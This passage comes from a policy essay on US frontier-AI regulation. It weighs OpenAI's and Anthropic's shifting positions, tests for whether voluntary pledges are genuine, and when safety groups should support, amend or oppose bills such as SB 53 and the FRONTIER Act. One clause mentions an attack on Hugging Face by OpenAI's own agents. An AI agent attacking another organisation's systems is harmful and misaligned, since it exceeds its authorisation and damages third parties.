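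OpenAI's positions have changed more. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the government should license developers of the most powerful models. After opposing SB 1047, the company asked the White House in March 2025 to shield developers from state AI bills if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That August it suggested that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. By June 2026 it wanted federal reviews of new models to be mandatory, and AI Central writes that OpenAI had reversed its opposition to California's safety bills by September.

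OpenAI may have changed its mind, and the attack on Hugging Face by its own agents would be a good reason to. A company that once preferred no rules might also want to help write them once they look likely. Under either explanation, OpenAI would support some federal law in 2027. The difference would show in how it responded to a bill stricter than it wanted, including whether it lobbied for amendments and which ones.

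Political donations are stronger evidence than public statements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was an early donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light national rules for AI and campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is imperfect evidence about OpenAI, but he also signed the September accord for the company. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. This counts in Anthropic's favour, although the company weakened its own pause pledge in the same month.

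### Objections to the tests

A test for genuine steps can become less informative once companies know what critics look for. Suppose half of all pledges are genuine, and 80% of the genuine ones come with published audits, compared with 40% of the forestalling ones. A published audit would then raise the chance that a pledge is genuine from 50% to 67%. If companies learned that critics look for audits, and 75% of forestalling pledges came with one, an audit would raise that chance only to 52%.

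This is less of a problem than it sounds, because those companies would have published audits, which might be useful. Tests are unreliable if a company can pass them merely by adding words to a pledge, such as a review date or a sentence in favour of future regulation.

AI Central raises a different worry, that large developers could use a voluntary scheme to write the later law. If Congress codified the accord's four layers, the six signers would already comply, while smaller developers would have to pay for the whole structure. A measure could then pass the test of building capacity and still lead to a bad rule. How serious this is depends on whom the law covers. In a statement released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the FRONTIER Act for covering only the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models.

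Telling a genuine step from a forestalling one always requires a guess about what stronger regulation was achievable. People can make that guess less self-serving by writing it down before the measure passes and asking someone on the other side to do the same. A campaigner who rated Warner's bill hopeless in August, for example, could not credibly call it a lost opportunity in October.

Finally, a measure can fail most of these tests and still save lives, even if it is vague and its sponsors are cynical. A poor result is a reason to do the break-even comparison carefully, but it can't replace that comparison.

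### Support, amend or oppose

Groups that want strong rules for frontier AI have variously supported partial measures, sought changes to them and opposed them. Hendrycks backed SB 53 as "a small but important first step". The policy analyst Charlie Bullock wanted changes to the June draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project strongly opposed that draft. It also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who rejected it more gently, appreciating the attempt but wanting states to keep the lead.

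Supporting a weak measure makes sense when it leaves room for stronger regulation, does something outsiders can check, and arrives when the stronger rule has failed or is years away. SB 53 met those conditions fairly well. Supporters can back it without claiming it is enough. Hendrycks said in the same statement that AI companies had often failed to follow through on voluntary commitments.

Amending a measure is the natural choice when most of it is good and one clause is the problem. The FRONTIER Act shows that this can work, since its sponsors narrowed the override of state laws in July and Trahan turned it into a floor in November. Roll Call reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in June in Massachusetts, her home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. Such pressure may have influenced her, but so may the Democrats' election victory.

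Asking for changes can lose a bill votes, and its sponsors may refuse. Groups therefore need to decide beforehand what they would do if refused. A threat to oppose a bill has little effect if everyone knows the group will back it in the end.

Opposition is most reasonable when a measure would take away protection that people already have, or are likely to get soon, and its sponsors won't change it. If the July bill had come to a vote unamended, defeating it would have left the laws of California, New York and Illinois in place. Those laws are much better than nothing, so opponents risked less by opposing the bill.

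Companies can sign a voluntary pledge without a vote, so critics can't block it and can only decide what to say about it. Safety groups should probably be more careful in what they say about pledges than about bills. People expect a company to praise its own safeguards, but praise from an organisation known for worrying about catastrophe may reassure them much more, and so do more to forestall a law.

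Wildeford makes the incrementalists' case well. Airlines voluntarily adopted safety standards through their industry associations, and those standards later became the foundation of federal rules. Regulators who try to anticipate a new technology often get it wrong, and it is safer to mandate a practice that has already worked somewhere. Voluntary practice can also have legal force before any new statute is passed. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so once most developers test for a danger, one that skips the test becomes easier to sue.

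An incrementalist can add that the people a weak measure protects are in danger now, whereas the stronger rule is only a forecast. A campaigner who refused all partial measures would have had to reject the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when it required countries to cut CFC use only by half.

People who reject half measures have a serious answer, part of which comes from Wildeford. In 1911 a dam failed at Austin, Pennsylvania, killing 78 people, and the state passed its first dam safety law as a result. Governments can learn from a disaster this way only if people survive it. Aviation also had decades to turn its customs into rules, and AI developers may not give governments that long. One reader of the essay went further, suggesting that voluntary commitments could be counterproductive because even a brief false sense of safety is too dangerous with this technology.

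Legislative attention is also scarce. If Congress passes only one major law on frontier AI in the next five years, that law may be the only protection in place when it matters. Someone who believes this should be much less willing to accept a weaker law to get it sooner. People who hold out for more can also help those who settle, because Warner's bill looks moderate next to a proposal to ban superintelligence permanently.

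Much of the disagreement is about how many chances there will be to legislate. An incrementalist who came to expect only one would have reason to hold out for a stronger law, and someone who rejects partial measures might accept more of them if they expected Congress to return to the subject every year.

Both will soon be able to apply this to two bills in Congress. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release a model. The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, relies on licensed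 private verifiers instead. Both bills will need to be reintroduced when the new Congress meets in January.

Someone who wants government review before release could oppose Trahan's bill as a partial measure or ask her to add the review. Asking is probably better while her text is unpublished, because changing a draft is easier than defeating a bill, and a group that asks now can still oppose the final version.
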